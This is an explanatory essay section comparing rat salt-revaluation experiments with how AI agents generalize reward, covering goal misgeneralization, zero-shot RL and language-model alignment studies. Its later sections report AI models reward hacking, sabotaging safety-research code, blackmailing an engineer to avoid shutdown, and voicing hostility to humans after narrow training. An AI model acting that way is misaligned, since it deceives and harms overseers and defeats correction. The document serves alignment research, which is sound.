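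Another experiment could test whether mild experience is enough to produce such a reversal. Young rats would recover from a slight thiamine shortage by eating food with a faint, distinctive flavor, and would later learn that a lever predicts a disgustingly strong squirt of the same flavor. The experimenters would then make them severely deficient. If the rats ran to the lever, generalization could produce the reversal, as the objection to the salt experiment requires. If they kept away while similar rats approached a salt lever, an inherited evaluator for salt would become more likely. For comparison, the thiamine rats would also need a familiar lever that predicted nothing, because thiamine deficiency makes rats seek new foods in general.

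Researchers can also produce some needs artificially. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (2025) describes a task in which eleven mice learned that one tone meant food was available and another meant water. The mice were short of both during training, so neither hunger nor thirst was new to them in the test. Experimenters could modify the task by teaching the tones to mice that had always had plenty of food, then switching on hunger for the first time. If the mice immediately favored the food tone, they could not have learned its value from eating while hungry. But raising a mouse that had never been even slightly hungry would be difficult, which is one reason sodium remains the more practical need to study.

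## What the experiments imply for artificial agents

A designer can test an artificial agent as the salt rats were tested, by training it under one set of conditions and then changing an outcome's value before the agent can experience the change. The result depends more on whether anything can still evaluate outcomes for the agent after training than on how well the agent learned.

### One agent, three designs

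Suppose a program controls a simulated rat. It can detect a cue for salt, approach the cue or back away, and read the rat's need for sodium, from 0 (plenty) to 1 (a severe shortage). The true reward for a squirt of salty liquid is −1.3 + 3 × need, so the squirt is worth −1.3 when sodium is plentiful and +1.7 in a severe shortage. The designer trains the program only at a need of 0, then sets the need to 1 and presents the cue without any salt.

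A caching agent stores one number for the cue. Training brings that number to −1.3, and the new need for salt doesn't change it, so the agent backs away. If this lets it escape the squirt, it may never learn that salt is now good.

A fitted agent also uses its need reading when it estimates value:

V = w₁ × salt + w₂ × salt × need

Here salt is 1 when the cue is present and 0 otherwise. After each squirt, training adjusts each weight in proportion to the prediction error and to the input that the weight multiplies:

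Δw₁ = α(r − V) × salt

Δw₂ = α(r − V) × salt × need

The weight w₁ settles at −1.3. But need was 0 on every trial, so w₂ never changed, however large the error was. What the agent does in a shortage therefore depends on the starting value of w₂. The agent approaches only if w₂ started above 1.3, and no test at a need of 0 could reveal whether it did.

A querying agent learns only that the cue leads to salt. When the cue appears, the agent passes this prediction and its current need to a reward function that is still available after training. The function returns −1.3 + 3 × 1 = +1.7, so the agent approaches the first time.

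| Agent | Value at need 0 | Value at need 1 | Source of the value at need 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caching | −1.3 | −1.3 | Past squirts |
| Fitted, w₂ starts at 0 | −1.3 | −1.3 | Starting weight |
| Fitted, w₂ starts at 3 | −1.3 | +1.7 | Starting weight |
| Fitted, w₂ starts at −3 | −1.3 | −4.3 | Starting weight |
| Querying | −1.3 | +1.7 | Designer's reward function |

The querying agent values salt in a shortage because its designer wrote the 3 into the reward function. If the designer had forgotten the need term, the agent would have backed away like the caching agent. Natural selection could have produced the same behavior in rats either by building an evaluator that responds to predictions of salt or by setting the starting value of something like w₂, and the salt lever test can't distinguish between them.

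More varied training would help the fitted agent. If its need had sometimes been 0.1, the squirt would have been worth −1.0 on those trials, and the agent could have learned that w₂ is 3. The salt rats may have generalized from mild shortages in a similar way. But the agent's extrapolation works only because the reward changes linearly with need. If the reward depended on the square of the need, the squirt would be worth −1.27 at a need of 0.1. The agent would learn a w₂ of 0.3 and predict −1.0 for a severe shortage, when the true value would be +1.7.

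### Reward during training and reward at run time

A neural network whose reward signal operates only during training resembles the fitted agent, or the caching agent if it has no input that signals the new condition. The reward adjusts the network's weights, so rewriting the reward function after training would not change the network's behavior until someone trained it again. A new condition can affect the network only through its inputs. If an input never varied in training, its effect depends on the starting weights, the network's design and whatever the network learned for other purposes.

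Beren Millidge argues in *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* (2023) that we shouldn't expect a learned policy, or rule for choosing actions, to adapt at once when its reward function changes, because it compresses a great deal of experience gathered under the old one. Yet hunger and fullness change what animals want throughout the day, even in insects, which have no cortex to plan with. Millidge concludes that some fairly simple learning method must let an outside system change an agent's objectives without retraining it.

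In the discussion of Millidge's essay, one reader asked why an animal couldn't treat its need as another input, as the fitted agent does. Millidge agreed that animals may do this, but said it can't be the whole explanation because the salt rats adjusted to a need they had never experienced. Byrnes argued that there is no real difference between a reward function that changes with need and an environment that changes. A gambler whose slot machines' odds change without notice is in the same position as one whose bodily needs change without any sensation. An indicator light would help both, but they would still have to learn what it means, and an agent that has only ever seen the light off can't do that.

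Millidge's own answer is the *Reward Bases* model, in which an agent learns a separate value for each kind of outcome and weights these values by its current needs:

V = m(salt) × V(salt) + m(sugar) × V(sugar)

If the cue predicts one unit of salt and no sugar, V(salt) is 1 and V(sugar) is 0. Changing m(salt) from −1.3 to +1.7 immediately turns avoidance into approach, so the agent can revalue the cue at run time without searching through possible futures. Something must still set m(salt) to +1.7, and Millidge thinks the hypothalamus mostly does this in the brain.

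The formula is exact only for a fixed policy, so it doesn't guarantee that an agent can blend old behaviors into a good new one. A reader gave the example of a driver at an intersection who has reasons to turn left and reasons to turn right, but should not steer between the two. Millidge cites work in which combined policies performed well anyway, but calls the evidence for large systems speculative.

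### What a language model has read

A language model differs from the fitted agent because its training text describes many conditions that the model has never been in. This text includes statements that animals short of sodium crave salt, so the data covers cases where need is not 0. If a user asks what a sodium-starved rat would want, the model can answer correctly without ever having needed salt.

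But that answer is a prediction about rats, and it doesn't necessarily determine what the model does when it faces a new situation itself. A model could learn from reading that the right value of w₂ is about 3 without any change to the weights that determine its actions. Similarly, in Byrnes's account, the thirsty rats knew that the lever brought sugar water, but this knowledge did not reach the inborn circuits that value a drink.

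The text a model was trained on may still help its reward training generalize. If developers reward honest answers in many settings, they may strengthen a broad concept of honesty that the model already learned from text, and the model could then apply it in settings where it was never rewarded. But the same rewards might strengthen a different concept that fits the training cases equally well, such as saying what raters will believe. The training rewards alone can't distinguish the two concepts, just as trials at a need of 0 can't distinguish one value of w₂ from another.

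Developers can also use a reward at run time. For instance, they can have a model write several answers and use a second network, trained on human ratings, to pick the best. The combined system is a querying agent. But the second network learned from examples how to score answers, so it is a fitted agent, and its scores may be wrong in conditions the raters never considered.

### Byrnes's 2020 proposal

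In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, Byrnes (2020) used the salt experiment to think about inner alignment, the problem of making sure that an AI agent pursues the goal its programmers built it to pursue. (Choosing a good goal is called outer alignment.) Byrnes described the genome as "trying" to give rats the goal of eating salt when they are short of it. This had apparently worked, and the rats had the goal before they ever needed it.

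Byrnes also suggested how programmers might do something similar. A separate module would receive signals from inside the AI and learn from labeled examples which patterns of activity come before a particular kind of event, such as a salty taste in the rat's case. The module could then detect when the AI was thinking about such an event and reward those thoughts, which might turn them into goals. Byrnes compared this to automated interpretability, the effort to work out what a network's internal activity represents. He was unsure whether his proposal was a good design.

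An AI that earned reward just for thinking about salt might spend all its time daydreaming about it. After readers questioned this part of the account, Byrnes proposed rewarding changes in the strength of the thought. Suppose the module's signal rises from 0 to 0.6 when the AI considers a plan to get salt, and then to 1 when it commits to the plan. The AI receives 0.6 and then 0.4. If it drops the plan, it loses 1, so the daydream earns nothing overall.

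In 2022, Byrnes listed six things in the post that were wrong or that now looked different. Some were about anatomy, such as giving the amygdala a job that Byrnes now assigned mainly to circuits involving the insula and the striatum. Three others matter more for AI:

- The post had described the rats' approach to the lever as a foresighted plan. Byrnes now pointed out that nibbling the lever achieved nothing, and suggested that expecting something good energizes whatever the rat is already paying attention to.
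- The post had rejected another design, in which the cortex earns reward for reporting its own thoughts, because the cortex could learn to send false reports. Byrnes now considered this argument weaker, since any learner may find ways to fool the system that evaluates it. People can make themselves salivate by imagining a cracker, for instance. Each time no cracker follows, the salivation system can learn not to be fooled, but Byrnes allowed that the planner might keep winning.
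- Byrnes had not known about the incentive learning experiments, which seemed to contradict the salt result.

In 2024, Byrnes marked the whole post as deprecated and directed readers to *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. The corrections leave intact the idea that inherited circuits evaluate learned predictions, but they weaken the case for using it to control an AI that plans. The salt lever experiment shows, at most, that such circuits can reverse an animal's response to a cue that comes seconds before the outcome. When rats had to choose an action for its later result, they usually needed to experience that result in the new state first. An AI with the same limitation might have to carry out a harmful plan once before its evaluator could influence the next one.

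### Would an ordinary planner do the same?

The 2020 post claimed that no standard machine learning algorithm could do what the salt rats did. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He imagined a very small world in which an agent either lacks salt or doesn't, and either presses a lever or does nothing. The agent learns by exploring that pressing the lever brings salt water. Its planner gives salt water a negative value while the agent has enough salt and a positive value once it is deprived, so the deprived agent presses the lever.

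Byrnes replied that the planner has no basis for the positive value. A program learning an Atari game has access only to the scores it has received, not to the code that calculates them. In a new need state, such a planner might predict the same rewards as before, or become less certain and explore. The rats instead went for the lever with enthusiasm.

Gleave agreed that a planner without access to the reward function would fail, but reported having mostly seen planning algorithms that could evaluate the reward in any state. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, can check whether any imagined position is a win because it has the rules built in. Its successor, MuZero, instead learns to predict rewards from the ones it has received. Byrnes then narrowed the post's claim to agents that learn about reward only from past rewards.

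Gleave's planner is therefore the querying agent, and the two researchers ended up agreeing about what it could do. The remaining question was whether the cortex can query the brain's true reward function. Byrnes doubts it can, because that function depends on hormones, thousands of pain receptors and the activity of millions of neurons, and no one could simulate all of this for an imagined event.

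A defender of the planning account could reply that the brain only needs to run the part that evaluates tastes, which an imagined taste might also activate. One of Byrnes's readers described choosing dinner this way, by picturing different dishes and noticing which seemed appetizing. This comes close to Byrnes's own proposal. But the sugar-water results are a problem for the idea of a planner with unlimited access, because it should value a drink correctly whether the drink is one step away or five, and the thirsty rats did not.

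### What natural selection optimized

In a comment on the 2020 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, called it "technically false in a way that should not be forgotten" to say that the genome had successfully installed a goal. Natural selection optimized only inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of an animal's genes its own offspring and its relatives' offspring carry. Rats have no concept of fitness. They evolved complicated machinery that, among other things, makes them value some imagined states that they have never experienced but that resemble states earlier rats experienced.

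On this view, the salt rats are an example of inner alignment failing, because a very simple objective produced animals that pursue many other things. Yudkowsky thinks people overlook this because they have similar machinery, so a craving for salt seems to them like a simple and natural result.

The toy example supports part of this argument. Need was always 0 in a salt rat's own life but not in its ancestors' lives, so selection could adjust something like w₂ over many generations, with the deaths of salt-starved animals serving as the error signal. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a training process produces good behavior in conditions it has never covered. Rats will also drink harmful lithium chloride because it tastes salty, so they inherited only an attraction to a taste that usually correlated with fitness.

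Byrnes replied that Yudkowsky had a different kind of AI in mind. *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"* (Byrnes, 2020) had distinguished two ways of building a powerful agent. In the first, an automatic process such as gradient descent searches through possible algorithms, as evolution did, and nobody knows what goals the winning algorithm will have. Byrnes accepts Yudkowsky's point for agents built this way. In the second, programmers write the learning algorithm themselves, along with another system that monitors and steers the learner as it learns. The programmers then play the role of the genome, so it makes sense to ask how the genome steers a rat.

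A learner that builds its own picture of the world starts without any concept of, say, a paperclip, just as a newborn rat has no concept of a lever. Programmers therefore couldn't write a goal about paperclips directly into its code. Some other part of the system must link the goal to the concept after the learner has formed it. Byrnes regards the salt rats as a working example of such a link.

Yudkowsky's side can reasonably reply that the genome's rule for salt works because selection tested it on countless animals and discarded the failures. Programmers will have to write rules for conditions that no AI has yet encountered, without that history of trial and error. Another reader, azsantosk, added that wanting to spread their genes would probably have helped our ancestors do it, yet evolution never gave people that goal directly. This suggests that even a simple goal may be hard to install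 in a brain-like system if it is abstract.

### Copying the brain's division of labor

Byrnes has since developed the proposal into a general account of the brain. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, a series Byrnes revised in January 2026, assigns more than 90% of the brain to a "Learning Subsystem" that learns from scratch. The hypothalamus and brainstem are the core of a "Steering Subsystem", which is mostly inborn and supplies the rewards. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes complains that researchers who work on both brains and AI mostly study how rewards change a learner and almost never study what the rewards should be.

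An essay in the magazine *Asterisk* argues for studying the steering part. It claims that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have neglected training signals, which evolution refined over a long time. As evidence, it cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning center. These findings fit the idea that brains have many specialized inborn signals, but they don't show what the signals are for.

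The essay's most interesting examples are social, such as a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired colleague. No inborn circuit could contain the concept of a scientist, so Byrnes proposes that small predictors learn which of a person's concepts tend to come before an inborn reaction, and link those concepts to the reaction. If this is right, inherited circuits can influence how people feel about things no ancestor encountered, and programmers might use the same method to make an AI care about people.

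But salt is unusually easy. Taste receptors signal when salt has arrived, so a predictor of salt can correct itself after every mistake. No sensor detects that someone has treated another person well. Programmers could have people label examples of kindness, but a predictor trained on those labels would be another fitted agent. In the discussion of *We need a field of reward function design*, Byrnes lists a related difficulty for AI systems meant to learn what people want: finding which parts of a learned world model, if any, correspond to a human or to human values.

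The same difference divides Millidge from one of the critics in the discussion of *Hedonic loops and taming RL*. The critic described humans as barely aligned on average and sociopaths as not aligned enough. Millidge replied that mammals are "exceptionally aligned" to their basic bodily needs, since people rarely manage to ignore hunger for long, and that this shows simple circuits can control a very complex learner. Millidge thinks people follow moral ideals less reliably because morality, unlike hunger, has no inborn drive behind it. If so, the evidence for reliable steering comes from needs like salt, while the hope for AI depends on something more like morality.

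A capable learner may also resist being steered. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses to try an addictive drug because they know it would give them a new goal. The salt rats couldn't have refused their injections and didn't know what the injections would do. An AI that understood its own steering system might avoid whatever would trigger a correction. Byrnes hopes programmers could steer an AI toward accepting correction, but they would have to do so before it was capable enough to plan around them.

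In another objection, a reader of Byrnes's call for reward design argued that no single reward, however clever, looks stable if a very capable system optimizes it hard enough. Millidge would answer that bodily needs have limits, since a rat with enough sodium stops wanting salt, and that designers could build similar limits into an AI. Byrnes also worries about the danger, and in July 2026 published a post titled *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (AI with general abilities like a person's).

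How much this matters depends on what kind of AI people build. Byrnes expects language models to fall short of general intelligence and researchers to turn to systems that learn continuously, as brains do. The *Asterisk* essay concedes that if large language models are enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's account of the brain has little bearing on AI safety. It also warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligent system.

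## Tests of how trained AI systems generalize reward

Most published experiments on AI systems include only some of the steps of a revaluation test. In some, the outcome keeps its value but appears in a new place, and in others the experimenter gives the agent the new value directly. None of them varies a bodily need. These experiments can show how far the effects of training extend, but not whether an AI system would benefit from anything like a rat's inborn evaluator for salt.

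### Coins, keys and chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train neural networks on simple video games, then tested them on altered versions.

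In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters put it in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Running right and reaching the coin had always earned the same reward, so the agent could not learn from the rewards which one mattered. In a maze game with a similar ambiguity, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalized by color, although shape had predicted reward equally well during training.

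Agents became much better at reaching the coin when just 2% of their training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the coin's position varied only within the last fifth of each training level. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere. Rats with no inborn evaluator would have to generalize in a similar way, from mild sodium shortages to a severe one.

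CoinRun resembles an extinction test because the agent had to rely on what it had learned before the coin moved. But the coin was worth 10 points wherever it was, so the experiment is more like moving a rat's salt to another compartment than making the rat need salt. *CoinRun* (2023) differs more from the rat experiments because its agent kept learning in levels where the coin had moved. The agent learned to go for the coin without receiving any information about reward in those levels.

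Langosco and colleagues also examined value estimates directly, which is much harder in a rat. Their system had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. The experimenters then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, but the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got that far.

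The actor and the critic, two parts of one system, had therefore learned different goals from the same rewards. Balleine's full rats also behaved inconsistently, since they kept pressing the lever but opened the food flap less. However, opening the flap less suited their being full, whereas the actor and the critic were both wrong about the coin.

Another game comes closer to devaluation. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory.

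The detours reduced the value of the remaining chests by delaying them. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, spending 20 steps on a useless key lowers a chest's value by 18%. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version with 10 keys and 3 chests, where at least seven keys are useless. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that valued keys for their own sake would behave almost like one that valued only chests, so training on such levels does little to separate the two.

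A surplus key is like food to a full rat, because the agent can still get it but no longer has a use for it. The agent behaved as though it relied on a cached value learned when keys were scarce. Unlike a rat's food, the keys had never been rewarding in themselves. The agent also did not have to sense an internal need, since the numbers of keys and chests were visible on the screen. That was the information it needed to adjust, but the agent had never needed to use it in training.

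### Agents that receive a new reward function

Zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to build agents that can adjust immediately. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it, the agent finds out the reward function only at test time, and must then act well without further learning or planning. Beforehand, it learns where different ways of behaving lead. It can store this as a successor measure, M(s, a, s′), which is the expected time it will spend in situation s′ after taking action a in situation s, with later time counting for less. The value of an action is then:

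Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) × r(s′)

Suppose pressing a lever brings one moment of salt two steps later, and each step of delay multiplies value by 0.9. M for salt is then 0.9², or 0.81. If salt is worth −1.3, pressing is worth about −1.05. If the experimenter raises salt's worth to +1.7, the value of pressing immediately rises to about +1.38.

A large environment has too many situations for an agent to list them all. One solution, called successor features, is to predict only a few features that the designer has chosen, such as how much salt and sugar will follow. Forward-backward representations instead learn what to keep track of. A forward network, F, summarizes where an action leads, and a backward network, B, summarizes each situation the agent might reach. Training adjusts them until F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) approximates M(s, a, s′) divided by how common s′ is in the data. The agent then compresses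 a new reward function into a short list of numbers, z:

z = average of r(s) × B(s) over the data

The agent chooses the action with the highest F(s, a, z)ᵀz. In the lever example, suppose half the data is salt and half is sugar, and B is (1, 0) for salt and (0, 1) for sugar. Dividing 0.81 by 0.5 gives an F of (1.62, 0) for pressing. If salt is worth +1.7 and sugar +1, z is (0.85, 0.5), and pressing is again worth about 1.38. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) notes that this step needs no further interaction with the environment.

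An agent of this kind, like the querying agent in the previous section, could pass the test that the thirsty rats failed, but only if someone supplied the new values. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes calculating z from a few sample situations whose rewards the agent knows. In this respect the agent resembles the rats that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty. It is a poor model of the salt rats, because no one had shown them that salt was now good.

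*Predictive representations* (2024), a review, points out that earlier animal revaluation studies effectively changed only rewards. Animals could therefore have passed these tests either by planning step by step or by storing a prediction of where each action eventually leads (a successor measure).

The review describes an experiment on people that can separate these possibilities. Participants learned that one starting point led through an intermediate stage to $10, and another through a different stage to $1. The experimenters then either swapped the two rewards or swapped the paths from the intermediate stages, without letting participants go through the whole sequence again. In both cases, the second starting point now led to $10.

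| What the learner stores | Choice after the rewards swap | Choice after the paths swap |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | First start (wrong) | First start (wrong) |
| Where each start eventually leads | Second start (right) | First start (wrong) |
| Every step of the path | Second start (right) | Second start (right) |

The two kinds of stored prediction give the same result for the salt lever, because the squirt came directly after the lever. The rats' success therefore does not show that they had a model they could search.

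Recent work on zero-shot agents mostly tries to explain and correct their failures. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that successor features can handle only rewards that the designer's chosen features can express, while forward-backward representations can in theory handle any reward. In practice, though, a network can represent only a limited number of features. According to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), the agent's behavior is guaranteed to be optimal only if the new reward is a weighted sum of the features it has learned. For example, if its features record how salty a drink is but not which salt it contains, no weighted sum of them can reward sodium and penalize lithium.

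Agents often learn from a fixed collection of past behavior, and *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* reports that they can make errors when estimating the value of actions outside it. The difficulties that *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists for the method include exploring well before the test and consistently getting close to the best possible performance. The survey also reports that forward-backward agents have done better than agents with successor features across a wider range of settings.

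Some researchers now relax the rule against adapting at test time. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) argues that the agent should search among the behaviors it has already learned, because the one the formula selects may not be the best. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) applies a similar search to goals that do not assign a fixed reward to each situation, such as spending equal time in two rooms. In theory, this method can recover every possible behavior, but only with infinitely many features, so a real agent will recover fewer.

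### Devaluation tests for language-model agents

Completed outcome-devaluation tests on language-model agents seem to be rare. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose one but have not run it. Two identical copies of an agent would earn rewards for responding to cues, one training briefly and the other for much longer. The experimenter would then devalue an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the copies that it was now worthless. The copies would get no feedback during the test.

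Setting the reward to zero in a separate phase resembles retasting, because the agent experiences the outcome's new value away from the original task. Telling the agent about the new value has no equivalent in rats, but researchers have done it with people. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Gillan and colleagues in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned to earn rewards. After hearing that some of the rewards were now worthless, the patients kept responding for them more often than healthy participants did.

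The two methods might have different effects. In another experiment Schulz and Scheuber describe, people learned to fear a face by receiving shocks, by watching someone else receive them, or by being told that the face predicted a shock. All three groups reacted when they could see the face. When it appeared too briefly for them to notice, the group that had only been told about the shock did not react.

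If an agent kept responding for a worthless outcome, Schulz and Scheuber would want to know whether its habits were too strong or its planning too weak. An agent with overly strong habits should make this error only after long training, and should still predict correctly which outcome each response produces. The error should also stop once experimenters silence the pathway in the agent's network that links cues directly to responses. An agent with weak planning should make the error even after brief training, predict outcomes less accurately, and continue despite the silencing. The silencing test requires an agent whose habit and planning components experimenters can locate separately.

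Unlike rats, language models are trained on text that includes descriptions of experiments like these, so a model might stop or continue responding simply because that is how subjects behave in those descriptions. To check for this, the experimenters could give a written history of the reward training to a copy of the model that had not gone through it. If this copy behaved like the trained one, the result would not show that experiencing the rewards had made a difference.

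Schulz and Scheuber tested how serious this problem is using a 2025 study in which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events. Three models from other developers correctly predicted how far a person's score would rise after reading the same texts and how far it would fall after reading a relaxation exercise. The scores therefore can't show whether GPT-4 was in anything like an anxious state or was continuing the text predictably. Schulz and Scheuber also reviewed 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or produce comparable states in them, and found that none included a test to rule out the second explanation.

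One experiment comes closer to the animal work, though it concerns learned helplessness rather than devaluation. Pairs of identical small language models took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but in each pair only one model's rewards depended on what it did. That model later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. If control made no difference, the probability of this result would be 1 in 65,536. Dickinson and Nicholas had made a similar comparison with salt and found no difference in how much their rats pressed. The two tests measured different things, but the language model experiment shows that the effect of past rewards on a language model can depend on whether it earned them.

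*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes another test, in which a model explores a maze of tiles with names such as Gold and Mold. After each move, the experimenter would adjust the model's internal activity along a direction that may represent how well things are going for it. If the model treats this as reward or punishment, it should later do better without any adjustments. After a phase with reversed adjustments, it should pursue Mold and avoid Gold. This would revalue the tiles, but the model would have experienced their new values before the test, so the result would show whether it can learn from such a signal, not whether it could pass the salt lever test.

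### Narrow training with broad effects

Most experiments on language models' values test whether good behavior carries over to situations that training did not cover. In these experiments the right behavior stays the same, whereas in the salt lever experiment it changed from avoidance to approach. A closer equivalent might be to reward an agent for deleting old log files, then put it in a situation where those files are the only record of an accident. The agent should now keep the files, although it has only earned reward for deleting them.

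In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training on a narrow task can have unexpectedly broad effects. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

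In a comparison condition, the users in the examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class. Training on these examples did not have the same broad effect, even though the code was similar. The broad effect seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. It was also much less specific than the effect in the salt experiment, where only the response to the salt lever changed.

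Later in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a similar spread from reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. They gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways its training had never rewarded. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. Safety training with ordinary conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

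*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a further study of this effect. Misalignment rose when models began to cheat, but not in runs that never learned to cheat. The effect was much weaker when the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, and those models scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

The researchers also tried to teach a model the same idea through made-up documents. The model then stated that cheating on its tasks was compatible with good values, even under adversarial questioning and in debate. But the misalignment still spread when the model learned to cheat. The thirsty rats showed a similar gap between what they knew and what they chose, although the cause may be quite different in a language model.

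### Training on reasons and on cases like the test

Documents were more effective in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied fictional dilemmas where Anthropic's Claude models could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations without software tools. The researchers concluded that in situations this training did not cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Their evidence was that the model misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude.

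This resembles the fitted agent in the previous section, whose behavior in a severe shortage depended on its starting weight. If the comparison is right, developers can either train the model on a wider range of situations or change its default behavior in situations that training doesn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues tried both. The table gives the average rate of misaligned actions for Claude Sonnet 4 across scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

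| Additional training | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with better ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The small effect in the second row is surprising, because every example showed the model refusing to misbehave in a situation much like the test. Examples that also explained the model's reasons worked far better. The advice examples were less like the test, since the user faced the dilemma, but they achieved the same result as the largest set with about 1/28 of the text. The quality of the answers was crucial, as the rate was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution,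 Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

A low score on this test did not guarantee good behavior elsewhere. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, while the model trained on giving advice had the best overall score on one of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Similarly, a CoinRun agent that had not learned to value the coin could still score well whenever the coin was at the end of the level.

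Kutasov and colleagues tried to change what the model fell back on by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The difference from *Shallow Beliefs* may be due to what the later training rewarded. In *Shallow Beliefs* it rewarded cheating directly, whereas Kutasov and colleagues' later training did not reward blackmail, so the documents could continue to guide their model. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training encourages it.

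The experiments also don't show how much the model had to learn through training. A copy of the model that had only read the advice conversations, without being trained on them, might have behaved just as well. After training on the documents, models answered somewhat differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, so they had not fully adopted the character the documents described.

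Other researchers at Anthropic are less optimistic about alignment training in general. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This fits the weak results from training on cases like those in the test, but Betley and colleagues found that a narrow set of bad examples could have broad effects. Developers therefore can't assume that the effects of training will match its breadth.

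Lindsey also warns that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to tell why they behaved as they did. Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods for examining a model's internal activity. These methods might detect a change in value before it affects behavior, but researchers would still have to work out what the activity represented, as they did with Tindell's recordings from the ventral pallidum.
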